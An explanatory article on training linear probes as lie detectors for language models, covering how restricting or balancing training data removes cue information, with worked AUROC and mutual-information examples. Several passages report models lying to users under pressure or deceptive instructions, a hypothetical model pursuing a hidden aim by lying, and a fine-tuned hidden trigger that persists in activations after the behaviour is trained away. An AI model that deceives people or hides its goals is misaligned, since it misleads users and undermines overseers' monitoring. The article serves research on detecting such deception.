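# Restricting and balancing the data used to train probes, and the information this discards

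## What a probe is and why its training data are restricted or balanced

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network to test whether they carry information about a property of the input or output. Researchers first used probes to study what networks learn. More recently, they have proposed using probes as lie detectors for large language models. The probe would run alongside the model and flag any statement the model makes but represents internally as false.

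A probe learns only from its examples, and the examples usually differ in more ways than the one under study. Suppose most of the lies in a training set come from conversations that open with an instruction to deceive. A probe can then score well by detecting the instruction, without learning anything about lying. Researchers usually restrict or balance the examples until the instruction no longer predicts whether the model lied. But the instruction may also be the reason the model lied, in which case this removes part of what the researchers wanted to find.

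### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, several thousand of them in a mid-sized model. The model computes a token's activations from that token and all the tokens before it, so the activations at the last word of an answer depend on the answer, the question, and any instructions at the start of the conversation. A probe applied to an answer may therefore detect properties of the prompt as well as the answer.

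A linear probe turns the list into a single score by a weighted sum. Write h for the activations at one layer, w for a list of weights of the same length and b for a constant. The score is

s = w · h + b

and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts it into a probability. To train the probe, a researcher collects answers with known labels, "lie" or "honest", records h for each, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The language model itself stays as it was. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such classifiers to thermometers at many points in a network. Their own probes predicted the class of an image, but any label will do.

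The researcher then tests the probe on examples it has not seen. Accuracy, the share of test examples it classifies correctly, is often a poor measure. If 5 answers in 100 are lies, a classifier that labels every answer honest is 95% accurate. Most work on lie detection therefore reports the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer. For example, suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score honest answers above lies, so its scores still carry information.

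A working detector needs a threshold, but AUROC is calculated without choosing one. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by tool-using agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of falsification cases when the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to allow them on 1%.

### The old worry about good scores

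Researchers trained classifiers on the internals of language systems before anyone called them probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice to 2015 work that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Early papers tended to treat a high score as a sign that the network had learned the property.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's high accuracy shows that the network encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task itself. They mainly tested part-of-speech tagging, where a probe must label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to encode these random tags, so a probe can succeed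 only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's gain of 0.1 points on the real task hardly justifies using it, because it can also memorise most of the random tags.

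This is a good argument for linear probes, but it addresses only one of two problems. Control tasks expose a probe that memorises, but not one that responds to something else in the activations that accompanies the property of interest. A "lie detector" that responds to the instruction to deceive would do badly on random labels, just as a real lie detector would, and its selectivity would look excellent. This second problem comes from the composition of the dataset, which hardly anyone had studied, as Belinkov remarked in 2021.

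The composition of a probe's training data can reverse the trend it shows across models, as a recent study of evaluation awareness found. Several groups have built probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model registers that it is being tested. They take the average activations on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on prompts that look like ordinary use, and use the difference as the probe's weights. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six wordings of each kind of prompt and wrapped them around identical tasks, which gave 36 probes per model. Across four models of one family, the correlation between model size and probe score was +0.94 with one probe and −0.82 with another, although the two differed only in the wording of the ordinary-use prompt. Four models is a small sample, but the trends held when Noël recomputed them on separate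 halves of the test items.

### A model under pressure

Suppose a probe must flag the lies of a model that answers factual questions, sometimes under a neutral prompt and sometimes under a prompt that gives it a reason to deceive. The model can answer the questions correctly. It lies often, but not always, when it has a reason to deceive, and seldom under the neutral prompt.

The set-up simplifies the one in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests a model on the same fact in two ways. Neutral questions establish what the model believes, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt then puts honesty in conflict with some other aim. The paper defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes intending someone to accept it as true. Under pressure, ten prominent models of the time lied on between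 27% and 63% of the items.

The *target* is the property the probe should detect, which in this example is whether an answer is a lie. A *cue* is any other property of the input or context that helps predict the target, and here the obvious one is whether the prompt applied pressure. A *cell* is the group of examples that share one value of the target and one value of the cue. This example has four cells, one of which is the lies told under pressure.

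To stop the probe from using the pressure cue, a researcher can change the examples or the activations. *Conditioning* means changing the examples so that the cue is either fixed or uninformative about the target. Its two main forms are restriction and balancing. Filtering also selects examples, but usually to exclude false answers that are mistakes rather than lies.

| Term | What the researcher does | In the lie-detection example |
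|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Keeps only the examples in which a cue has one value | Keep only the answers the model gave under pressure |
| Balancing | Drops, adds or reweights examples until the cue no longer predicts the target | Drop lies told under pressure until lies are equally common under both prompts |
| Filtering | Keeps examples according to what the model knew, believed or answered | Keep only the questions the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt |
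| Erasure | Transforms the activations to remove the cue and leaves the dataset alone | Subtract from the activations the component that separates pressure from neutral |

The filtering example comes from *Did you lie?*, in which Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built a set of trivia questions for testing lie detectors and took a correct neutral answer as evidence that the model believed it.

### Why remove the pressure cue

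The simplest reason to restrict or balance a probe's training data is that a probe can appear to detect lies when it is responding to the prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers from models under a helpful-assistant prompt and false answers from the same models playing roles such as a flat-earther, so the prompt alone predicted the label perfectly. One published probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 on these data to 0.328 when both true and false answers followed the role-playing prompts. Part of that fall may have other causes, since a true answer is also less likely and less obedient in such a context. Another probe, whose training data already paired honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt, barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

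A cleaner demonstration uses data that contain no lies. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and another party asks for it. For one control, he trained probes to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one, and he wrote the model's replies himself so that none of them named a value and none could be false. The probes still separated the two instructions with an AUROC between 0.989 and 1.000, or between 0.66 and 0.95 when he tested them on new rounds of the game with new wordings. Someone who saw only the score and the label "deception probe" would have wrongly concluded that the probes had detected lies.

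### What removal may cost

In the same game, the instruction changed the models' behavior as well as giving away the label. When Jayabahu let the models write their own replies, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of the relevant trials under the honest instruction and in 68.8% under the deceptive one. Gemma-2-9B never lied under the honest instruction and always lied under the deceptive one. The models' internal states must therefore have carried information about the instruction that affected their answers.

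Now suppose the researcher keeps only the answers given under pressure, both lies and honest answers. Any internal state these answers all share, such as a general readiness to deceive, is now constant across the training set, so the probe cannot learn to detect it. The probe can learn only what separates a lie under pressure from an honest answer under pressure. That difference may be exactly the right thing to detect, but it may also be a much weaker signal than the one the restriction removed.

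Researchers disagree about how to interpret probes trained on data in which the prompts differ between classes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of examples in which the model's reply was the same factual statement, but one followed an honest prompt and the other a deceptive prompt. Each probe had to predict which prompt preceded the reply. Across 2,000 such probes, the choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well they detected deception on other data, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent. But Jayabahu's control shows that this kind of training set is not enough, by itself, to determine whether a probe detects intent or only the presence of the instruction.

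There is some evidence that such probes detect intent, or are at least useful. On one part of MASK, a probe trained with the standard prompt pair had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while one trained with a pair about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked the second pair after seeing the results, so the gain is an upper estimate. Still, a probe trained only on a difference between prompts generalized modestly to answers that the model wrote itself in quite different situations.

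### Nuisance cues and contextual cues

Whether to remove a cue depends on what kind of cue it is. A *nuisance cue* predicts the target only because of how someone made the dataset. If a team collected lies with one prompt template and honest answers with another, the template is a nuisance cue, and a probe that relies on it will fail when the template changes. A *contextual cue* predicts the target in the setting where the probe will be used, and the model itself may use it. Pressure from an employer's instructions is a contextual cue if employers do press the model to mislead customers and the model tends to comply.

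The dataset does not determine whether a cue is contextual or a nuisance. Two laboratories could have the same file of prompts, answers and labels but different aims. One wants to monitor a customer-service assistant whose operators sometimes pressure it to mislead people. The other worries about a model that has learned a hidden aim in training and will lie to pursue it without being prompted. Pressure is a contextual cue for the first laboratory but a nuisance cue for the second, because it will not be linked to lying in the cases the second cares about. The model computes its activations from the text, so both laboratories also have the same activations, and no statistic computed from the file can distinguish the two situations.

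A successful probe for pressure also does not show that the model uses the information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the general point with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a person finding their way with the map uses only the information about the streets. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change something and observe the model's behaviour, as Jayabahu did when he swapped the instruction and counted the lies.

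Cues often combine relevant and incidental features. For example, pressure may cause a model to lie, while the wording of the pressure prompts merely reflects who wrote them. Noël's results suggest that the wording can outweigh the pressure. A researcher would then want to keep the pressure in the prompts but vary their wording.

How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors from a "strong hope". Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and it can be useful even if it responds to something that only accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, it has to support confident claims about what a model believes, which they consider well out of reach for current methods. A probe that relies on the pressure cue might be good enough for the weak hope, but it would be nearly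 useless for the strong hope because it would provide evidence about the model's prompt rather than its beliefs.

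## Deciding which question the probe should answer

Once a researcher knows that pressure predicts lying in the data, there are three questions they might want to ask:

1. Can a probe detect lies from the activations in the population as it comes, with lies more common under pressure?
2. Can a probe detect lies better than someone who knows only which prompt the model received?
3. Does the model use the pressure when it produces a lie?

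A lab monitoring a customer-service assistant only needs a probe that detects lies in conversations as they naturally occur, but if the lab is worried about a hidden aim, the probe must add information beyond what can be inferred from the prompt.

A probe's score cannot show whether the model uses the pressure. Causal probing, as *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calls it, can test this by changing the activations and observing what happens to the output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compared a linear probe with the model's own yes/no answer in the same run, and found that models can encode which of two events causes the other without expressing it in their answers. Hewitt argues in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* that it is still worth knowing what people can easily extract from a network, even if the network doesn't use it for its own predictions, because they may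 adapt the network to other tasks.

The other two questions do have a common measure, and a small example is enough to show how different their answers can be.

### A probe that detects only the prompt

Suppose the model from the pressure example gives 1,000 answers, half of them under each prompt:

| Prompt | Honest | Lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Pressure | 100 | 400 | 500 |
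| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

Suppose a probe has learned only to tell the two prompts apart. It gives every answer under pressure the same high score and every answer to the neutral prompt the same low score. If the researcher counts a high score as "lie", the probe correctly classifies 400 lies and 450 honest answers, an accuracy of 85%.

Its AUROC is also about 0.85. There are 450 × 550 = 247,500 ways to pair a lie with an honest answer. The lie scores higher in the 180,000 pairs that match a lie under pressure with a neutral honest answer, and lower in 5,000. The remaining 62,500 pairs are ties, because both answers came from the same prompt. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 211,250 / 247,500.

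Within either prompt, every lie ties with every honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.5. Balancing the data so that lies are equally common under both prompts has the same effect, because a lie is then no more likely than an honest answer to get the high score. The probe therefore does fairly well on the original population but adds no information beyond which prompt was used.

### How much the prompt gives away

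Accuracy and AUROC don't split neatly into a part due to the prompt and a part due to everything else. Information, measured in bits, does. Let Y be the label (lie or honest), C the cue (neutral or pressure) and R the activations, where R stands for "representation". The uncertainty about the label, or its entropy, is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of answers with label y and the sum runs over both labels. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. With 45% lies, H(Y) is 0.99 bits.

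Someone who learns the prompt is less uncertain. Under the neutral prompt 10% of the answers are lies, which leaves 0.47 bits. Under pressure 80% are lies, which leaves 0.72 bits. The average over the two prompts, H(Y|C), is 0.60 bits. The prompt therefore carries about 0.40 of the original 0.99 bits, and this reduction is the mutual information between the cue and the label:

I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

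The same construction gives a measure for each of the first two questions:

- I(R;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|R) is how much the activations reveal about lying in the population as it comes.
- I(R;Y|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|R,C) is how much they reveal to someone who already knows the prompt.

A short argument connects them. Someone who learns both the prompt and the activations ends up equally well informed whichever they learn first, so

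I(C;Y) + I(R;Y|C) = I(R;Y) + I(C;Y|R)

The last term is what the prompt would add for someone who already has the activations. If the activations reveal exactly which prompt the model received, it adds nothing and the term is zero. Then

I(R;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(R;Y|C)

Conditioning on the cue therefore discards exactly I(C;Y), which is 0.40 bits here, and leaves at most 0.60 bits for any probe to find. The assumption is plausible, since Jayabahu's probes distinguished honest from deceptive instructions almost perfectly on prompts like those in their training data.

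I(C;Y) depends only on the four counts in the table, not on the model's internals, so it is the same at every layer. It would also be the same for a pure nuisance cue, such as a meaningless code word that appeared in the same 500 prompts and that the model ignored.

### When conditioning reveals information

Conditioning can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions. It believes the answer is "yes" for 500 and "no" for the other 500, and it lies on a random half of each group. The researcher records the activations at the end of each question, before the model answers. These activations reveal what the model believes but not which word it will say.

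| Model believes | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 250 honest | 250 lies |
| No | 250 lies | 250 honest |

The belief alone doesn't help to predict a lie, since half the answers in each row are lies. The word alone doesn't help either. But if the researcher keeps only the answers in which the model said "yes", the lies are exactly those in which it believed "no". Here I(R;Y) is 0 and I(R;Y|C) is 1 bit, where C is now the word. This relationship is called exclusive-or, because the label is "lie" when exactly one of belief and word is "yes".

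The general formula covers this case too. Rearranged, it is

I(R;Y) − I(R;Y|C) = I(C;Y) − I(C;Y|R)

and with the numbers from the table both sides are −1. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) uses the exclusive-or to make the wider point that if two variables are independent, conditioning on a third can only increase the information between them.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, distinguish two quantities that this difference combines. Redundancy is information about the label that the activations and the cue each provide alone. Synergy is information about the label that only the two together provide. Conditioning on the cue removes the redundancy and adds the synergy, so the change in information is synergy minus redundancy. Because these can cancel, a researcher who finds the activations just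 as informative after conditioning can't conclude that the cue was irrelevant.

This can't happen in the same way if the cue can be read exactly from the activations, because the activations then already contain any information that they and the cue provide together. If the researcher in the yes/no example waits until the model has output its word, the activations contain both the belief and the word. I(R;Y) rises to 1 bit, and conditioning on the word doesn't change it.

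A linear probe may still fail, though. Suppose the activations store the belief and the word as two separate numbers, each 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For any weighted sum, the scores of the two lying combinations add up to the same total as the scores of the two honest ones, so the lies can't all score higher. Restricting the data to "yes" answers makes the problem easy for the same linear probe. (A real model might also compute whether its belief and its word agree, in which case a linear probe could detect lies without any restriction.)

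### An average, two prompts and a balanced set

Papers sometimes describe a result as "conditional on the prompt" when the phrase could refer to any of three quantities. The first is I(R;Y|C), the information averaged over both prompts. The second is I(R;Y|C=c), the information within a single prompt c, which restriction measures. The third is the information in a balanced dataset, which is a different population from the original.

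To see how far apart they can be, we can return to the 1,000 answers and suppose that the activations contain only the prompt and an internal signal that marks every lie told under pressure and is absent under the neutral prompt. The table compares the probe that detects only the prompt with the best probe that can use both.

| Data | AUROC, prompt only | AUROC, prompt and signal | Information in the activations (bits) |
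|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Neutral prompt only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pressure prompt only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Average over the two prompts | – | – | 0.36 |
| Balanced, four equal cells | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The average is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.72 = 0.36 bits, because each prompt accounts for half the answers. Adding the 0.40 bits from the prompt gives the 0.76 bits in the first row, as the identity requires.

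The balanced set gives 0.50 bits although the activations have not changed. Under pressure, 80% of the original answers were lies, so there were only 0.72 bits of uncertainty for the signal to remove. Balancing makes half of them lies, which raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. The result also depends on how the researcher balances the data. If lies made up 10% of the answers under both prompts, it would be 0.23 bits. Balancing usually leaves fewer examples as well. Papers that report 0.72, 0.50 or 0.36 bits could be describing the same model and signal.

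Restricting the data can even guarantee that a probe finds no information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tests whether activations recorded before the answer reveal if a model is about to refuse a question or answer it wrongly. The obvious cue is whether the question concerns events after the model's training data end. All 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were on such questions, so keeping only questions about earlier events would have left no refusals, and therefore no uncertainty for a probe to reduce, whatever the model represents. To control for date, Kazei had to use the questions about later events, comparing the refusals with the 246 wrong answers there.

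### Information that a linear probe can use

Mutual information is awkward for judging probes because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. A model computes its activations from the text, and no computation can increase the mutual information between the text and a label, so by this measure the activations can never be more informative about lying than the conversation itself. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. If every sentence is replaced with its own arbitrary whole number, the numbers have the same mutual information with any property as the activations of a good language model do, although nobody would want to train a probe on them.

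Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) defines probing as estimating mutual information, and recommends always using the best possible probe, without artificial limits on its complexity. Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong goal, because the interesting thing about a network is how much easier it makes a property to extract. Their position seems more practical for lie detection, because the detector will be a small classifier and information it can't extract won't help it.

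Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already supplied a measure that takes difficulty into account. They begin with encrypted messages, which contain all the information in the original text and are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Their measure, V-information, starts from a set V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear probes. Each predictor f takes the activations R and returns a probability for each label. The uncertainty that remains is the average surprise of the best predictor in the set:

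H_V(Y|R) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[R](Y), over all f in V

Here f[R](Y) is the probability that f gave to the label that turned out to be correct. A predictor that gives the correct label a probability of ½ every time scores 1 bit, and one that is always certain and right scores 0. The usable information is the reduction compared with the best prediction that ignores the activations:

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

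V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and it is the information available to a linear probe if V contains only linear probes. V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so that extra input never makes the best prediction worse. A linear probe can ignore input by setting weights to zero.

Computation can increase usable information but not mutual information. Decrypting a message increases its usable information, and each layer of a language model may do the same for its input. In the yes/no example, if the activations store belief and word as separate numbers, they contain 1 bit of information about lying, but a linear probe can't use any of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation that encodes a label in a strongly nonlinear way can have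 high total information and low usable information.

Usable information is also easier to estimate from a sample than mutual information, which is difficult to estimate when each example consists of thousands of numbers. Probe training already roughly estimates usable information, because it usually minimises the average surprise. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks as the number of examples increases and grows with the complexity of V.

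### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues extended this measure to several inputs and used it to answer the second question, whether the activations add anything to what a researcher already knows. They call the method conditional probing. For the lie detector, it would work like this:

1. Choose a baseline B, which holds what the probe should get no credit for. Here it is a single number, 0 for the neutral prompt and 1 for pressure.
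2. Train a probe on the baseline and the activations joined into one list, and measure its average surprise on new examples.
3. Train a second probe on the baseline alone, with zeros in place of the activations, and measure it on the same examples.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second.

The result estimates

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

The researcher can keep all 1,000 answers with the hidden signal. For these answers, the best probe using the baseline alone has an average surprise of 0.595 bits, and adding the activations lowers this to 0.234 bits. The difference of 0.361 bits equals I(R;Y|C) in the previous table because a linear probe can use all the information in this example.

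The older practice was to train separate probes on the activations and the baseline, then subtract the baseline's score from the activations' score. The probe on the activations then has to recover everything the baseline provides before the difference can show anything new. Hewitt illustrates this with part-of-speech tagging, on a sentence in which "record" appears both as a noun and as a verb. A baseline that is given each word out of context assigns both the same tag and gets 75% of the words right. A representation that encodes the part of speech only for words that depart from their most common tag gets 25% right by itself, so subtracting the separate scores gives −50 points. Together with the baseline it gets everything right, so conditional probing gives +25 points.

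### Part of speech in the deeper layers

Something similar, though much less extreme, had affected earlier comparisons between the layers of real models, which found that part of speech was easier to extract from early layers than from later ones. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the layers might differ only in how easily a probe can identify the word itself, and knowing the word is often enough to guess its part of speech.

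Hewitt and colleagues tested this with linear probes. Their baseline was the model's input layer, which represents each word without its context. In RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers above the input layer, this baseline leaves about 0.336 bits of uncertainty over which of 17 part-of-speech tags a word has.

| Bits | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty left by the layer alone | 0.117 | 0.129 | 0.161 |
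| Uncertainty left by the layer and the input layer together | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.116 |
| Gain, subtracting separate probes | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| Gain, conditional probing | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 |

Subtracting the results of separate probes suggests that a fifth of the gain disappears between layers 4 and 12, but with conditional probing the loss is about 3%. The information the network derived from context remained accessible almost to the end.

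Subtracting the older method's result from the newer one's cancels the baseline's own score and leaves the uncertainty given the layer alone minus the uncertainty given the layer and the input together. This difference measures information that the input layer has and the deeper layer no longer makes available. It is 0.008 bits at layer 4 and 0.045 bits at layer 12. The deeper layers were gradually losing the identity of the word, and the older method counted this as a loss of grammar. Accuracy measured on one layer at a time is misleading in the same way. It falls from 97.6% at layer 4 to 96.9% at layer 12, but with the input layer added it falls only from 97.7% to 97.5%.

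The correction was sometimes smaller. In ELMo, an older model with two layers above its input, the gain for part of speech was larger at the first layer than at the second by both methods. It fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits by the old method and from 0.22 to 0.20 by the new one. For the names of people and places, and for sentiment, conditioning didn't change the pattern across layers.

### What conditional probing leaves open

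Conditional probing and restriction can disagree even when they hold the same cue fixed. In the yes/no example, a linear probe that receives both the belief and the word still can't detect lies, so the conditional gain is zero. A linear probe trained only on the "yes" answers detects them perfectly. The results differ because restriction lets the researcher fit different weights for each value of the cue, while conditional probing fits one set of weights for all values. A researcher who suspects that lies look different under different prompts should try both.

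Conditional probing also doesn't produce a detector that is unaffected by the cue. The probe in step 2 receives the prompt twice, once as the baseline and once through the activations, and it can put weight on both. The method measures what the activations add to the baseline. Training a probe that doesn't respond to pressure still requires changing the training data or the activations.

The result also depends on what the researcher puts in the baseline. One demanding baseline uses the whole text, or at least its wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the wording of the inputs from several well-known probing studies, without access to the language model. In one study, probes identified the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of a model's users with 94% to 98% accuracy, and Garg's classifiers reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played and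 written to reveal those attributes, so, as Garg says, the scores can't show whether the model represents its users.

Probes for the truth of statements did better. A classifier that used only the wording reached 97% to 99% accuracy on statements about which of two numbers is larger. But when Garg trained it on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97%. The probes had evidently learned something that the wording of the training statements didn't supply.

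Kazei made a similar comparison for a probe that predicts whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly. The probe on the activations scored 2.4 percentage points higher than the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question. Its margin was 3.0 points on questions about events before the cutoff, but it scored 2.5 points lower on the obscure questions among them. All these differences are within the variation between splits of the data. The refusal probe had a larger margin of 7.4 points. Kazei subtracts the classifier's score from the probe's, so his margins may understate what the activations would add if they were combined with the question's features.

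Even a correctly measured conditional gain depends on both the model and the dataset. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, and probed them for the total precision of those studies. The baseline was the sampling error that each study reported. When Garg moved to data in which sampling error dominated, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, measured as a share of the variance explained. It fell because the new data left less to gain over the baseline, not because the network had lost half of what it represented. The most that a linear probe could have gained from the complete input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the network still recovered about 95% of it.

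## Choosing the population the examples come from

Changing the data can change which property a probe learns to detect, as well as how much the probe adds to a baseline. The score doesn't show this change in property. Properties that differ across a whole population often coincide within a narrow part of it, and a probe trained on that part may learn any of them.

### A trigger with four branches

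Järviniemi (2024), in *An experiment on hidden cognition*, asked whether a model still tracks a fact about its situation after training has stopped it from acting on that fact. Each prompt listed details of a fictional user, such as age, gender and education, and asked for a short description of a topic such as light. Järviniemi fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to use the word "surprise", or a variant of it, whenever the details satisfied this rule:

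| User | The rule holds if the user | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Employed man | has a doctorate | 25% |
| Man without a job | is married | 33% |
| Woman with a premium account | has a secure connection | 50% |
| Woman without a premium account | is not 45 years old | 67% |

Each row covers a quarter of the users. The rule is deliberately complicated. Järviniemi argues that a probe is unlikely to predict very accurately whether the rule holds unless the model itself has computed this. He balanced the examples so that the rule held for half of them, and trained linear probes on the activations at the first token of the answer.

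Before any fine-tuning, the best probe was 74% accurate. After 100,000 training examples, the model followed the rule about 99% of the time, and a probe at layer 13 was 100% accurate. Järviniemi then trained the model to answer normally regardless of the user's details. The surprising answers disappeared within about 200 examples, but probes could still predict the rule with about 90% accuracy. After 10,000 examples, the probe at the best layer was still about 85% accurate.

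The 74% may look odd, since the original model had no reason to compute an arbitrary rule. But much of it could come from gender alone. The rule holds for 7/24 of the men (the average of 1/4 and 1/3) and for 14/24 of the women. Women therefore make up 14/21, or two thirds, of the users for whom it holds, and men make up 17/27 of the others. Someone who guesses "yes" for every woman and "no" for every man is right about two thirds of the first group and 17/27 of the second. In the balanced data the two groups are the same size, so the accuracy is

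½ × 2/3 + ½ × 17/27 = 35/54

or about 65%.

A weighted sum of several details does better. Suppose a rule of thumb still predicts "no" for every man. For a woman, it adds 2 points for a secure connection and 1 point for any age other than 45, subtracts 1 point for a premium account, and predicts "yes" if the total is above ½. The only women it gets wrong are 45-year-olds with a secure connection and no premium account. Its accuracy on the balanced data is 43/54, or about 80%. A linear probe could use the same weights if the activations contained only a list of the user's details.

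So a probe can reach 74% without the model computing the rule. The later figures of 85% and 90% are harder to interpret. They are well above what Järviniemi measured before fine-tuning, but not far above what a weighted sum of the details could achieve, and fine-tuning may only have made those details easier to extract. Järviniemi calls the experiment "quite uninformative" and says he should have used meaningless features, which the original model would have had no reason to process.

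If a researcher had restricted the data to employed men, perhaps to stop the probe from relying on gender and employment, the rule would have been just "has a doctorate", which is given in the prompt. Järviniemi's probes for gender, another detail in the prompt, were 100% accurate even on the original model. A probe for the doctorate would probably do about as well before fine-tuning, after it, and after the behaviour had gone, so its accuracy would not show whether the model computes the rule. On the balanced data for all users, "has a doctorate" predicts the rule with an accuracy of 25/42, or about 60%.

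### True statements without the word "not"

Researchers often restrict a population without meaning to. Early datasets for truth probes consisted mostly of simple affirmative statements, because those are easy to write and label. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, trained probes on seven such datasets, covering topics like animals, cities and companies, using activations from LLaMA 30B. The probes generally did well on topics left out of their training data, but five of the six did worse than guessing on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

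They suggest that a probe trained on such data might detect that a statement "is true and contains no negation", that it is true and commonly believed, or that it is true and easy to verify online, since all of these coincide with truth in the training data. Some of this restriction is unavoidable, because researchers can label only statements they know to be true or false. They could improve the dataset by adding negations, but they still couldn't reliably label statements about questions nobody has settled.

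Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", LLaMA-2-70B gives higher probability to the true ones, with a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability of the text. For the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. If the activations represent how closely Paris and France are associated, a probe trained only on affirmative statements can use that association as a sign of truth, and it will then be wrong about negated ones.

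Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the geometry with two directions in the activations. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, and the other reverses when a statement is negated. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out whatever marks a statement as negated, the activations are roughly

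h = m + t g + t p k

where m is the average, g is the general direction and k is the direction that flips. True and false affirmative statements differ by 2(g + k), and true and false negated statements differ by 2(g − k).

If a simple probe built from the difference between class averages, like Noël's, sees only affirmative statements, its weights are proportional to g + k. How well it separates negated statements then depends on

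(g + k) · (g − k) = |g|² − |k|²

which is negative if k is longer than g. In that case the probe doesn't merely fail on negated statements but ranks the false ones above the true ones.

Training on equal numbers of both kinds solves the problem. The average of g + k and g − k is g, so the flipping direction cancels out. The table shows this for a general direction of length 1 and a perpendicular flipping direction of length 1.5.

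| Statement | Position along g | Position along k | Score, affirmative-only probe | Score, probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | 1 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 1 |
| Affirmative, false | −1 | −1.5 | −3.25 | −1 |
| Negated, true | 1 | −1.5 | −1.25 | 1 |
| Negated, false | −1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | −1 |

The affirmative-only probe has the larger scores and looks better on affirmative statements. It uses a property that predicts truth in those statements.

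These numbers resemble measurements from a small model. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used facts written in all four forms to compute the truth direction for each polarity in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cosine between the two directions was −0.415, compared with −0.38 for the table. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked a false negated statement above a true one about 92% of the time. The general direction, computed from both polarities, had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

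### How much of the other kind is enough

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained new probes on all seven original datasets plus 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still performed poorly on negated scientific facts. The model may have no general representation of truth, or the training data may have included too few negated statements. The original datasets held about 16,000 statements, so only about 3% of the training data was negated statements they had added.

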